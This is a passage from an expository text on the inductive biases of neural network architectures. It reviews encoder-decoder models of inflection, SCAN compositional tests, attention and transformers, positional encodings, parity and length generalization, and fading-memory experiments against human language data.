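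*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that the trick assumes the two languages have similar word order, at least at the beginning of a sentence. An encoder that reads in both directions depends less on this similarity.

The same reasoning suggests a bias relevant to Pinker and Prince's objection about reversed words. When an encoder reads a word in the normal order and the decoder must produce it in reverse, the last sound read is the first sound produced. Reversal might therefore be easier than copying for a plain encoder-decoder to start learning, whereas the 1986 network had no bias toward either. Attention weakens this effect because it lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every position, not just the last.

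### The past tense again

By 2018 encoder-decoders with attention were the standard tool for producing inflected words. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used one to reopen the past-tense debate. Their network read a verb sound by sound in both directions and wrote its past tense sound by sound. It received an arbitrary symbol for each sound, with no phonetic features, and learned a vector for each symbol during training. They used 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and withheld a tenth for the final test. For comparison, they trained a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules.

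| Learner | Training verbs | New regular verbs | New irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 99.8% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Rule-learning program | 96.0% | 100% | 0% |

The low score on new irregular verbs is reasonable, since a speaker who has never heard *threw* should say *throwed*. All the network's errors on irregular verbs were regularized forms like *throwed*, and it produced no blends like *ated*. It got a few unfamiliar irregulars right, including *slung*, by analogy with *clung* and *flung*.

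The design also answers several objections to the 1986 word code. The Oykangand words for "straight" and "ramrod straight", which had the same code in the 1986 model, are different sequences here and get different representations, while *slit* and *silt* share the vectors for their sounds. The designers no longer have to supply candidate answers. Kirov and Cotterell kept the same training verbs throughout, and the network still changed its answers for individual verbs, switching between *clinged* and *clung* before settling. They did not find the broader decline and recovery that Rumelhart and McClelland had reported. Homophones remained a problem, and Kirov and Cotterell left open whether unnatural patterns such as reversal would be harder to learn.

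The encoder-decoder network comes closer than its predecessor to the kind that Ramsey and Stich thought could threaten rationalism, because its architecture contains nothing made for speech. But the designers still divided words into sounds and paired each verb stem with its past tense. They also trained it on far more verbs than a young child knows.

### Fifty networks as fifty speakers

A network can get real verbs right without generalizing to new ones as people do. Albright and Hayes had asked English speakers for the past tenses of invented verbs such as *rife*, which could become *rifed* or *rofe*. Kirov and Cotterell compared how often people produced each form with the probability their network assigned to it. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, were 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The correlations for the rule-learning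 program were 0.35 and 0.36.

These figures came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times from different random weights. Every network learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Some of this variation may come from the measure, because the networks usually gave over 98% of the probability to one form, so the rankings could depend on tiny differences in probability.

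Corkery and colleagues therefore trained 50 networks and treated each as one speaker. The correlation was now 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular forms. The networks also produced too many irregular forms. They tended to change *chind* to *chound*, whereas people usually left it unchanged. The rule-learning program fitted best in six of eight comparisons with human productions and ratings. Stopping the training early improved the networks' fit, but at that stage they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

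The agreement networks in the previous section mostly found the same solution whatever their starting weights. The architecture and the data determined how the encoder-decoder networks handled familiar verbs, but much of how they handled new ones was left to chance. The design also has no bias toward endings over beginnings. When Corkery and colleagues trained a network on verbs spelled backwards, it still grouped them by the sounds that determine the regular past tense, even though those sounds now came first.

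### When the regular pattern is rare

In English, the regular past tense is also by far the most common, so a learner that only extends the majority pattern can look as if it is using a rule. German plurals make it easier to tell the difference because none of their five main endings covers a majority of nouns. In 1995 Marcus and colleagues argued that *-s*, which appears on about 4% of nouns, is the default that speakers use when nothing else fits. They predicted that networks would fail to learn this default because networks extend whatever is frequent.

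McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns, half of which rhymed with real German words while the rest sounded unusual. They then trained 25 copies of Kirov and Cotterell's design on German nouns and tested them on the same invented nouns. The table gives the percentage of responses with each ending.

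| Ending | Speakers, rhyming | Speakers, unusual | Networks, rhyming | Networks, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-e* | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| *-(e)n* | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| *-er* | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| *-s* | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Speakers used *-s* a little more often for unusual words, as Marcus's theory predicts, but they also used *-(e)n* more often, so the results didn't fit the theory of a single default well either. The networks instead used *-e* more often, which was reasonable given their training data, in which about two-thirds of one-syllable nouns take *-e*. They were biased towards the most common pattern among similar words, whereas speakers varied more and used less common endings when a word sounded odd.

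A network can learn a rare default in principle. In *Probing Neural Network Generalization using Default Patterns*, Prickett, Niu and Pertsova (2025) trained an encoder-decoder and two other models on a simple artificial language. The models had the most difficulty with rare defaults, but eventually learned them and applied them to new words.

Work on Spanish shows that networks can also extend an irregular pattern more readily than people do. Some verbs use a special stem for "I" in the ordinary present and for every person in the subjunctive, which expresses wishes and doubts. For example, *poner*, "to put", has *pongo* and *ponga* but *pones*. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2025) compared encoder-decoder transformers with 107 Spanish speakers on invented verbs. The speakers used the special stem in 33% of their responses and the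 networks in 43% to 49%.

A second study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), changed the architecture. The input included grammatical labels such as "first person" and "singular", whose order carries no meaning. Three designs gave the labels one fixed position, and two others numbered them along with the letters. When only 10% of the training verbs had the special stem, the fixed-position designs got 68% to 70% of forms right, and the others got 59% and 53%. When 90% had it, all five scored between 81% and 83%. Building in the assumption that label order doesn't matter therefore helped most when verbs with the special stem were scarce. But the fixed-position networks still did not generalize like people. On invented verbs, they spread the special stem through the subjunctive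 but not to the "I" form, where speakers were most willing to use it.

Sarah Payne and Jordan Kodner argue in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025) that encoder-decoder networks still produce too many irregular forms and do not follow the course of children's learning. The networks also perform poorly when trained on only a few forms of each word. Payne and Kodner estimate that a child's input contains 500 to 1,000 different words, whereas Kirov and Cotterell's network was trained on 3,500 verbs. Encoder-decoder networks can learn the past tense, contrary to the old claim about neural networks, but the evidence that they learn it as children do is weak.

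### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Baroni designed a test of whether encoder-decoders reuse what they learn. In their miniature language, SCAN, commands translate into sequences of actions. *Jump* becomes JUMP, *run twice* becomes RUN RUN, and *jump twice and run* becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. The language has about 20,000 commands, and the experimenter chooses which ones to withhold from training.

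In the random test, the network trains on 80% of the commands and has to carry out the rest. In the new-verb test, the training commands include *jump* only by itself, along with all the commands that use other verbs, and the network then has to carry out commands such as *jump twice*. Baroni reports average scores from later, more carefully tuned experiments, including some with a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together instead of one by one.

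| Test | Recurrent encoder-decoder | Convolutional encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 100% | 100% |
| New combinations with *jump* | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| *Around* combined with *right* | 2.5% | 56.7% |

In their original experiments, Lake and Baroni also ran a length test. They trained the networks on commands that required up to 22 actions, then tested them on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. On the new-verb test, the best of these early networks got only 1.2% right.

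Untrained output units explain the failure with Marcus's *blicket* but not the one with *jump*, because the network had produced JUMP many times. However, *jump* only ever appeared alone in training, which could be evidence that it doesn't combine with other words. The test with *around right* avoids this problem, because *right* is used exactly like *left* in training, except that it never appears with *around*. The recurrent networks did even worse on this test than on the one with *jump*.

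The success on random commands shows that the networks were not just memorizing. A new command such as *look around left twice and jump right twice* joins two halves that the network has already seen. The networks combine familiar pieces well but do not treat *twice* as an operation that applies to any verb. Separating reading from writing does not lead them to do so, because the encoder still represents the verb and its modifier together in a single vector. Nothing in the design makes *twice* contribute to the vector for *run twice* in the same way as it does for *jump twice*.

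Baroni reports that the convolutional network's errors do not fit the idea that it had learned some of the rules but not others. It carried out *jump left after walk* correctly but failed on *jump left after run*. He concludes that networks can be productive without having systematic rules, and for SCAN the evidence supports him. This does not show that networks could never acquire such rules, because changes to the architecture and the training soon produced very different results.

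### Training on many small grammars

In 2019 Jacob Russin and colleagues built in the missing separation by giving an encoder-decoder two streams, one to decide which input word to consult next and the other to supply that word's meaning. It averaged about 91% on the new-verb test, with large differences between runs, but still failed most of the length test. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues traced part of the length problem to the marker that ends each output, because a network trained only on short outputs learns to stop early. A transformer that represented positions by their distance from one another scored 100% on a version of the test with slightly longer training examples.

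In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer encoder-decoder but changed its training. Each training episode used a new small grammar with its own word meanings, and gave the network a few worked examples and a new command to carry out. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to infer them from the examples and combine them. On new grammars, it gave the systematic answer about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. It made almost no errors on the new-verb test in SCAN but got everything wrong on the length test.

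The network therefore learned its preference for reusable parts from the practice grammars the experimenters chose, not from its architecture or SCAN's ordinary examples. This learned preference is stored in the weights and acts as a built-in bias when the network learns a new grammar. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* that this training supplies the variety across tasks from which a learner can work out what grammars have in common. The result shows that a network can acquire the bias, but not that children acquire it the same way, since children do not practise on thousands of artificial grammars.

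Cacioli also tested whether ordinary next-word prediction could produce a similar higher-level generalization. Small transformers learned which shape went with each familiar noun but stayed at 50% to 52%, about chance, on new nouns. This is weak evidence of a limitation. The networks had to pick which of two shapes belonged to a noun they had never seen. No learner could beat chance at this without an example that reveals the answer, and the described procedure includes none.

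Large pretrained models can solve SCAN if the prompt helps them divide the problem. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that split commands into parts and built up the answer. It scored at least 99% on every version, including the length test. With a prompt that only demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, it scored 16%. The model evidently had the necessary abilities, but the experimenters showed it how to divide the problem. Neural networks can thus now solve SCAN, though the successful methods add something that the plain encoder-decoder of 2018 lacked.

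### Removing the split

Like most large language models, the OpenAI model had only a decoder, which treats the input and output as one sequence and repeatedly predicts the next word. Ordinary text has no natural boundary between input and output, and a single decoder can learn from every word of it. The decoder can then answer a question by continuing the text after the question. In a long conversation, it can also reuse its stored calculations for earlier words and process only the new ones.

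Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google compared the designs in their 2020 paper *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They trained transformers to restore missing stretches of text and then tuned them for particular tasks. The scores below are averages on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests.

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder with separate weights | 83.3 |
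| Encoder and decoder with shared weights | 82.8 |
| One network, input words connected in both directions | 81.8 |
| One network, each word connected only to earlier ones | 74.7 |

Using the same weights for reading and writing lowered performance by only half a point, much less than preventing input words from using later words did. Most of the encoder's advantage in this comparison therefore came from reading in both directions, which a single network can also do.

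Which architecture handles unfamiliar tasks best depends on the training. In 2022 Thomas Wang and colleagues found that decoder-only models did best immediately after learning to predict text, but models that could read their input in both directions did best after further training on many tasks.

Biao Zhang and colleagues at Google compared encoder-decoders with decoder-only models again in 2025, using models of about 150 million to 8 billion weights. The decoder-only models made better use of computation during initial training. After both kinds were trained to follow instructions, the encoder-decoders performed as well or better and ran more efficiently. Zhang's group also built T5Gemma by turning Google's pretrained Gemma decoders into encoder-decoders. With two billion weights in each half, T5Gemma beat the original two-billion-weight decoder by about 7% after instruction training. The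 two models took roughly the same computation to run, but T5Gemma had more weights, which may explain some of the gain.

These comparisons suggest that the encoder-decoder division is a fairly weak structural prior, at least for transformers with plenty of data, although Baroni called it a strong one. Designers can share weights between the two halves or remove the encoder with little loss in performance, and they can later convert a trained decoder-only model into an encoder-decoder. As with gates, performance scores do not show which rule a network learns when its examples fit more than one. The division also mattered more in the recurrent networks of 2014, where the encoder had to pass the whole sentence to the decoder as a single vector, and the order of reading changed the BLEU score by almost five points. The strong constraint in those networks was the single-vector link, which attention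 removed.

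## Attention and the transformer: retrieval by content

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector linking encoder and decoder was too small for long sentences. They kept the encoder's vector for every word and gave the decoder a different mixture of these vectors at each step. This mixing is called attention, and it is the last of the three structures that Baroni counts as strong priors.

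### A weighted average of stored vectors

The encoder reads a sentence in both directions and stores a vector hⱼ for each word j, which reflects the words on either side of it. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder compares its previous state sᵢ₋₁ with every stored vector:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.

The function a is a small network trained with the rest of the model. It gives each stored vector a match score e. The second equation, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1, and the third uses those weights to average the stored vectors.

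Suppose a sentence has three words with match scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder receives 0.67h₁ + 0.24h₂ + 0.09h₃. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 would raise the first weight to 0.95. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the error signal can pass back through the average and improve the matching without labels for which English word corresponds to which French one.

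Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention to translate English into French. The table gives their BLEU scores.

| Longest training sentence | Single summary vector | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention network trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the network with a single summary vector trained on sentences of up to 50. Attention may not explain the whole difference, since only the attention network had an encoder that read in both directions. But the single-vector network got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention network trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more. We would expect this pattern if the single vector was the problem.

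The weights also show which words the network used. For *European Economic Area*, it first translated *Area* as *zone*, then worked backwards through the other two words. It gave weight to both words in *the man* when translating *the*, because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether. In their transformer, the words of a sentence exchange information through self-attention. Multiplying each word's vector by three learned matrices gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of one word is compared with the keys of all the words, and the resulting weights average their values:

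yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the softmax of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d.

The dot product q·k multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of entries, keeps the scores moderate. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors typically has a size of about 8. A difference of 8 between two scores would make one weight nearly 3,000 times the other, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no signal for training. Dividing by √64 brings the typical size down to about 1.

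In *the boys near the car greet the guy*, a query at *car* could match the key of *boys* and retrieve the information that the subject is plural. The LSTM in the agreement studies had to preserve that information with its gates while it processed the words in between, whereas a transformer keeps the vector for *boys*. In a transformer, information passes between any two words in one step, but in a recurrent network it passes through every intervening word. However, the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the sentence's length.

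A single average blurs together whatever it retrieves, so the transformer computes several in parallel, each in a separate head. The original base model had eight heads, each with its own matrices and 64-entry vectors, so one head could retrieve a subject while another retrieved a neighbouring word. A small network then processes the result at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. The encoder and decoder each had six of these layers.

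When a transformer learns to predict the next word, it must not have access to that word. A mask therefore sets the match scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

A larger version of the model trained for three and a half days on eight processors. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems.

### Why word order has to be supplied

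Self-attention without a mask contains nothing about order. In *dog bites man*, the new vector for *dog* is a weighted average of the values of all three words. *Man bites dog* has the same queries, keys and values, so every pair of words has the same match score as before. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, *dog* gets exactly the same new vector, and so do the other two words. If X lists the word vectors in order, P rearranges the list and F is the self-attention layer, then

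F(PX) = PF(X).

Rearranging the input to attention only rearranges its output. The small network after each attention step processes each position separately, so any stack of these layers has the same property. A transformer that averaged its final vectors to classify a sentence would give the same answer for *dog bites man* and *man bites dog*, whatever its weights. Elman's network processes words one after another, so its answer can depend on their order.

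A mask partly restores information about word order. In the first layer, the last word's vector still doesn't depend on the order of the earlier words, so *man* gets the same vector after *dog bites* as after *bites dog*. In the second layer the two vectors can differ, because the vector for *bites* now includes information about *dog* only if *dog* came first. A masked network can also calculate positions. If every text begins with a special marker and one head spreads its weight evenly, the marker receives a weight of 1/i at position i. Most designers still supply positions explicitly, and each way of doing so adds its own bias.

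### What position encodings add

Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each word vector. It consists of pairs of the form sin(ωp) and cos(ωp), where p is the position and each pair has its own frequency ω. The dot product of the pairs for positions p and r is

sin(ωp)sin(ωr) + cos(ωp)cos(ωr) = cos(ω(p − r)),

which depends only on the distance between the positions and is largest when the distance is zero. Neighbouring positions therefore have similar codes. Random query and key matrices scramble this similarity at the start of training, but the regularity makes it easy to learn relations such as "the previous word", which was the designers' aim.

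"Attention Is All You Need" also reports nearly identical translation quality when the model learns a separate vector for each position. Learned vectors build in fewer assumptions, since the vector for position 7 starts out no more like the one for position 8 than the one for position 80. However, if the training texts stop at position 512, the vector for position 513 keeps its random starting value. Marcus described the same problem for unfamiliar words such as *blicket*.

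Rotary encodings, which many large language models use, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The strength of a match then depends on the content of the two words and the distance between them, but not on where they are in the text. This builds in the assumption that a relation between words works the same way early and late in a text. Elman's network has the same assumption built in because it uses the same weights at every step.

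ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") adds an explicit preference for recent words. It subtracts m(i − j) from the match score between word i and an earlier word j, so the penalty grows with distance. The designer fixes a different slope m for each head. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, used four heads with the slopes below. The other columns give the weight of an earlier word relative to the current one if both match the query equally well.

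| Slope | 10 words back | 100 words back |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.08 | less than 0.0001 |
| 1/16 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 1/64 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 1/256 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The first head is almost confined to the current phrase, while the last can still use words from several sentences earlier. A sliding window instead cuts off everything beyond a fixed distance in each layer, but information can travel further through several layers. With a window of five words including the current one, four layers reach back 16 words.

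### Preferring rules that depend on few symbols

Other preferences come from attention itself. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured one of them in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, using strings of zeros and ones. The sensitivity of a rule is the probability that changing one randomly chosen symbol changes the answer. For strings of three symbols, "copy the first symbol" has a sensitivity of 1/3 because only the first symbol matters. "Give the more common symbol" has a sensitivity of 1/2. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1 because changing any symbol changes the answer.

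A function chosen at random from all possible functions would have a sensitivity close to 1/2. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights at random from a wide range, most transformers computed functions with very low sensitivity. LSTMs also fell below 1/2 but were more sensitive than transformers. With the smaller starting weights that designers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and transformers still had the lower sensitivity.

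They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 symbols with random answers, so that there was no rule to find. Both kinds fitted the training strings perfectly, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions.

The most striking result came from two versions of parity on strings of 40 symbols, with 30,000 training examples.

| Rule | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 symbols | fails | generalizes well |
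| Parity of four fixed positions | generalizes well | near chance on new strings |

On the second task, computing the parity of four particular positions in the string, the LSTM got every training example right but learned nothing that carried over to new examples. The transformer could learn the task from as few as 2,500 examples, and it still found the exact rule when up to a fifth of the training answers were wrong. A model reading from left to right needs only one bit of memory to track the parity of the whole string, but for the second task it must also know which four positions count. Attention can pick out positions directly but has trouble combining all the positions in a string.

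Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that the preference for low sensitivity directly explains the transformer's success with four positions. With strings of 20 symbols, both networks learned both rules. The difference disappeared on related tasks with strings of varying length, and on film reviews the transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference makes transformers worse at recovering a rule when some of the input symbols, rather than the answers, are wrong.

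### A solution that training rarely finds

Transformers can represent parity. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one by hand that computes it, but training did not produce their solution. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn.

If a head gives equal weight to 100 symbols, changing one symbol moves the average by only 1/100. Parity requires this small change to reverse the answer. A transformer can do this through layer normalization, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries. If the spread is 0.01, the division magnifies differences a hundredfold. But the magnification depends on a precise balance among the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, even tiny random changes to its weights will on average produce large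 errors. In the landscape picture, where height is error, the solution is at the bottom of a very narrow hole. Copying the first symbol doesn't have this problem, because a head can put nearly all its weight on that symbol.

They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, restarting ten times for each length. For parity, the region of low error around the solution became steadily narrower as the strings got longer. For three less sensitive rules, including "give the more common symbol", the region was far wider and its width hardly changed with length. Transformers did sometimes learn parity at length 25. In those runs, the error dropped suddenly when the network entered a steep region.

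Letting the network write down intermediate answers removes the difficulty with parity. For 1011, the number of 1s so far is odd, odd, even, then odd. Each answer depends on the previous one and one new symbol, so no step is very sensitive. With this method, Hahn and Rofin found little narrowing even for strings of about 300 symbols. The bias against parity therefore applies to computing the answer in a single pass, but not to every way of using a transformer.

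Their theorem covers only very long inputs and transformers without a mask, whereas most language models have one. It also describes the loss landscape, not the path that training takes through it. Still, unlike a list of what an architecture can represent, it explains why a network might fail to learn a rule that it can represent.

### Which rules extend to longer inputs

A network can learn a rule for strings of up to 50 symbols and fail on strings of 100. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked which rules carry over to longer strings. They studied transformers with a mask and either learned position vectors or no position vectors.

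Huang and colleagues' answer uses a small programming language. Its programs can count how many earlier positions meet a condition, compare counts, look at nearby positions and distinguish positions that recur regularly, such as odd and even ones. They cannot refer to an arbitrary distant position by its number. The researchers prove that if such a program exists for a rule, an idealized learner that always picks roughly the simplest transformer that fits will eventually extend the rule to inputs twice as long as its training inputs. Because real training differs from this idealization, they also ran experiments, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on lengths from 101 to 150.

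Copying shows how the theory works. To copy *cab*, a transformer can find the earlier occurrence of the letter it has just written and output the letter that came next. This takes two layers, one to record which letter preceded each position and one to find the match. The method fails on *abac*, where *a* is followed once by *b* and once by *c*. As the theory predicts, transformers extended copying to longer strings when no symbol was repeated but had difficulty when symbols could repeat. The proof that no program exists for the general case is that, for an input of length N, the programs can pass on only an amount of information about the first half that grows with the logarithm of N, while copying an arbitrary string requires an amount that grows with N.

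The same two-layer method applies to Marcus's example. After *a blicket is a*, it finds the earlier *a* and retrieves the word that followed, *blicket*. Because the mechanism copies whatever vector it finds, a transformer does not need to learn a separate association for each flower. This doesn't fully answer Marcus, because training may still have pushed the output for a word that never appeared in training towards zero. But it does give the transformer a general bias towards repeating what followed the same word earlier, which the simple recurrent network lacked.

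The experiments also covered 17 artificial languages that finite automata can recognize. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The trained transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four, which included parity and a language in which the last symbol other than *e* must be *b*. An LSTM can easily recognize the second of these by closing its input gate at every *e* and keeping the last value it stored, but a transformer has to find the most recent relevant symbol among all the others, however far back it is. Earlier work had found that LSTMs do well on all 17 languages.

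To recognize strings that consist of an even number of *a*'s and nothing else, a program must be able to distinguish odd from even positions. Transformers without position vectors can still count well enough to recognize balanced brackets. The theory does not cover rotary encodings or ALiBi, so it may not predict how current language models behave.

### Adding a memory that fades

A transformer, unlike a person, keeps every word in its context exactly. Elman argued that a limited memory could help a learner, but Rohde and Plaut later failed to find the benefit. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested the idea in transformers in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They multiplied each attention weight by a number that fell with the distance between words, and kept this memory limit fixed throughout training. Their small models learned from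 about 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

At first the fading memory made predictions slightly worse. The models misspelled words, apparently because fading began at once and disrupted even the pieces of a single word. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer of about three to seven words in which nothing faded. In ten paired runs that differed only in the memory, this version predicted text slightly better than the ordinary transformer. It also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. Its accuracy was 1.0 percentage points higher, and 2.3 points higher when the training text was ten times as large. Subject-verb agreement was among the areas that improved, and no area got significantly worse.

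Thamma and Heilbron consider the simplest explanation for the gains to be that most related words in a text are close together, and a model with a fading memory doesn't have to learn this. They also mention a richer explanation, that losing exact words forces a learner to form abstractions, but their results don't distinguish the two. They added the buffer after the first attempt failed, which somewhat weakens the case for a human-like limit, though the later gains on BLiMP and the larger text did not influence that choice.

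The limit taken from human memory improved learning, but it made the trained models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Such predictions use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For example, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

Clark and colleagues had found the opposite for reading. Their transformer trained with ALiBi matched reading times from six collections significantly better than one without it, but adding ALiBi to an already trained model made the match worse. ALiBi uses a mixture of slopes rather than a single rate of forgetting, which may explain part of the disagreement.

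Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several limits on attention across two model sizes and three training texts. They tested ALiBi and sliding windows, which depend on distance, as well as a forget gate in the attention layer and stick-breaking attention, which depend on the words in between. In stick-breaking attention, each well-matching nearer word uses up part of the weight before more distant words get any. If two nearer words each take half of what is left, a third word farther away can receive at most a quarter of the total. This resembles theories in which people forget a word because similar words interfere with it, not because time has passed.

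None of the limits significantly improved the match with reading times in any of the six settings, and sliding windows always made it significantly worse. ALiBi matched reading times better than the ordinary transformer in only two settings. Limits that depend on the intervening words gave the best match in five of the six, but the differences were too small to support a firm conclusion. The earlier success with ALiBi therefore seems to depend on details of the model and the text.

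Bu and colleagues also tried Elman's idea of a memory that starts limited and grows. When they weakened the forget gate as training went on, the model scored higher on BLiMP than every model with a fixed limit. A similar schedule for ALiBi brought no gain, although Masato Mita and colleagues had reported in 2025 that gradually relaxing a distance-based limit improved grammar.

Reading times are an uncertain measure of whether a network learns as people do. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that as language models become larger and more powerful, their surprisal captures less of the effect of word probabilities on reading. A good match between surprisal and reading times may reflect how much a model has learned about rare words rather than which generalizations it learns easily.

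### How much the preferences matter

One view is that a transformer has almost no bias and succeeds because of the amount of text it learns from. This view has some support. An ordinary transformer has no built-in tendency to favour nearby words, and Thamma and Heilbron expect a fading memory to help less when a model trains on billions of words, since the model can then learn from the text that related words are usually close together. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible, because every sentence contains evidence about how far apart related words are.

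Data cannot replace every bias in this way. Training strings of up to 50 symbols, however many there are, do not determine the answer for a string of 150. Even when training and test strings are the same length, the amount of data needed depends on the architecture. A transformer learned the parity of four positions from 2,500 examples, while an LSTM failed with 30,000. On the full parity task, the LSTM does better than the transformer, so the transformer is not simply less biased or more capable.

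In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2022) argues that the supposedly "weak" and "general" biases of different networks lead them to behave very differently on the same data. He proposes treating an untrained architecture as a linguistic theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and a trained network as one grammar in that space. He allows that blank-slate arguments were "perhaps" valid for the simple networks of the 1980s. This concedes too much, because the past-tense network already had a bias built into its code for speech sounds.

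Baroni also notes that 12 of the 13 relevant papers at a 2018 workshop on analysing neural networks studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the change. This is a weakness if architectures are theories, because results for one do not automatically support the other.

The evidence favours Baroni on artificial strings, where the preferences are large and researchers can partly explain them. It is weaker for ordinary text, where the difference in sensitivity was inconsistent and the effects of fading memory were small. None of these preferences concerns phrases. Baroni writes that transformers have no preference for structure over sequence, "at least, by conscious designer decision". They could still have an unintended preference for structure, since a network that retrieves words by their content may learn "the auxiliary of the main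 clause" more easily than "the first auxiliary".

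## Training on ambiguous examples: letter strings and English questions

Researchers can test whether a network learns "the auxiliary of the main clause" more easily than "the first auxiliary". As in the letter-string puzzle, they train it on examples that fit both rules, then test it on examples where the rules give different answers.

A preference that recurs across training runs has three possible sources. The architecture or the training procedure may make one rule easier to learn. The procedure includes the random starting weights, what the network has to predict and when training stops. Earlier data can also matter, because a network already trained on other text brings what it learned to the new task. The architecture and procedure are set before the network sees any data. A preference learned from earlier text also acts as a bias in the new task, but it does not correspond to an innate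 constraint.

### Generalizing from one to four examples

Kharitonov and Chaabouni used this method with very little data. They compared four encoder-decoder designs: LSTMs without attention, LSTMs with attention, convolutional networks and transformers. They trained each design 100 times from random weights, so earlier data played no part. Only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices, changed between runs.

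| Task | Training examples | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | one run of 10 to 40 a's gives equally many b's | one b for each a, or always the same output |
| Arithmetic | one run of 5 to 20 a's gives twice as many b's | double the number, add a fixed number, or always the same output |
| Letter strings | four strings of nine letters, such as *aaaabaaaa* gives *b* | copy the middle letter, or copy the fifth |
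| Composition | 40 symbols with their translations, some of them also after *thrice* | translate three times, or ignore *thrice* |

They measured preferences in two ways. One was the percentage of runs that followed a rule on every test input. This percentage is easy to interpret, but it misses weak preferences, because a run with even one mistake isn't counted as following any rule.

The other measure, description length, also detects weak biases. Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the test inputs and identical copies of a network that has learned the training examples, but only the sender knows which outputs a given rule assigns to the test inputs. The sender transmits these outputs in small batches, using the network's predictions to compress them. An output to which the network gives probability p takes −ln p units, called nats, so it takes 0.69 nats if p is 0.5 but only 0.01 if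 p is 0.99. After each batch, both sides retrain their networks on the new outputs as well. The total number of nats is low if the network already predicts the rule's outputs or learns to do so from a few more examples. When two rules are compared, the network is biased towards the one with the lower total.

The table gives the percentage of runs that followed each rule perfectly. The counting and doubling columns use the longest training example, and the last column uses networks trained on *thrice* with 36 of the 40 symbols.

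| Network | Count | Double | Copy middle letter | Copy fifth letter | Apply *thrice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 100 | 94 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
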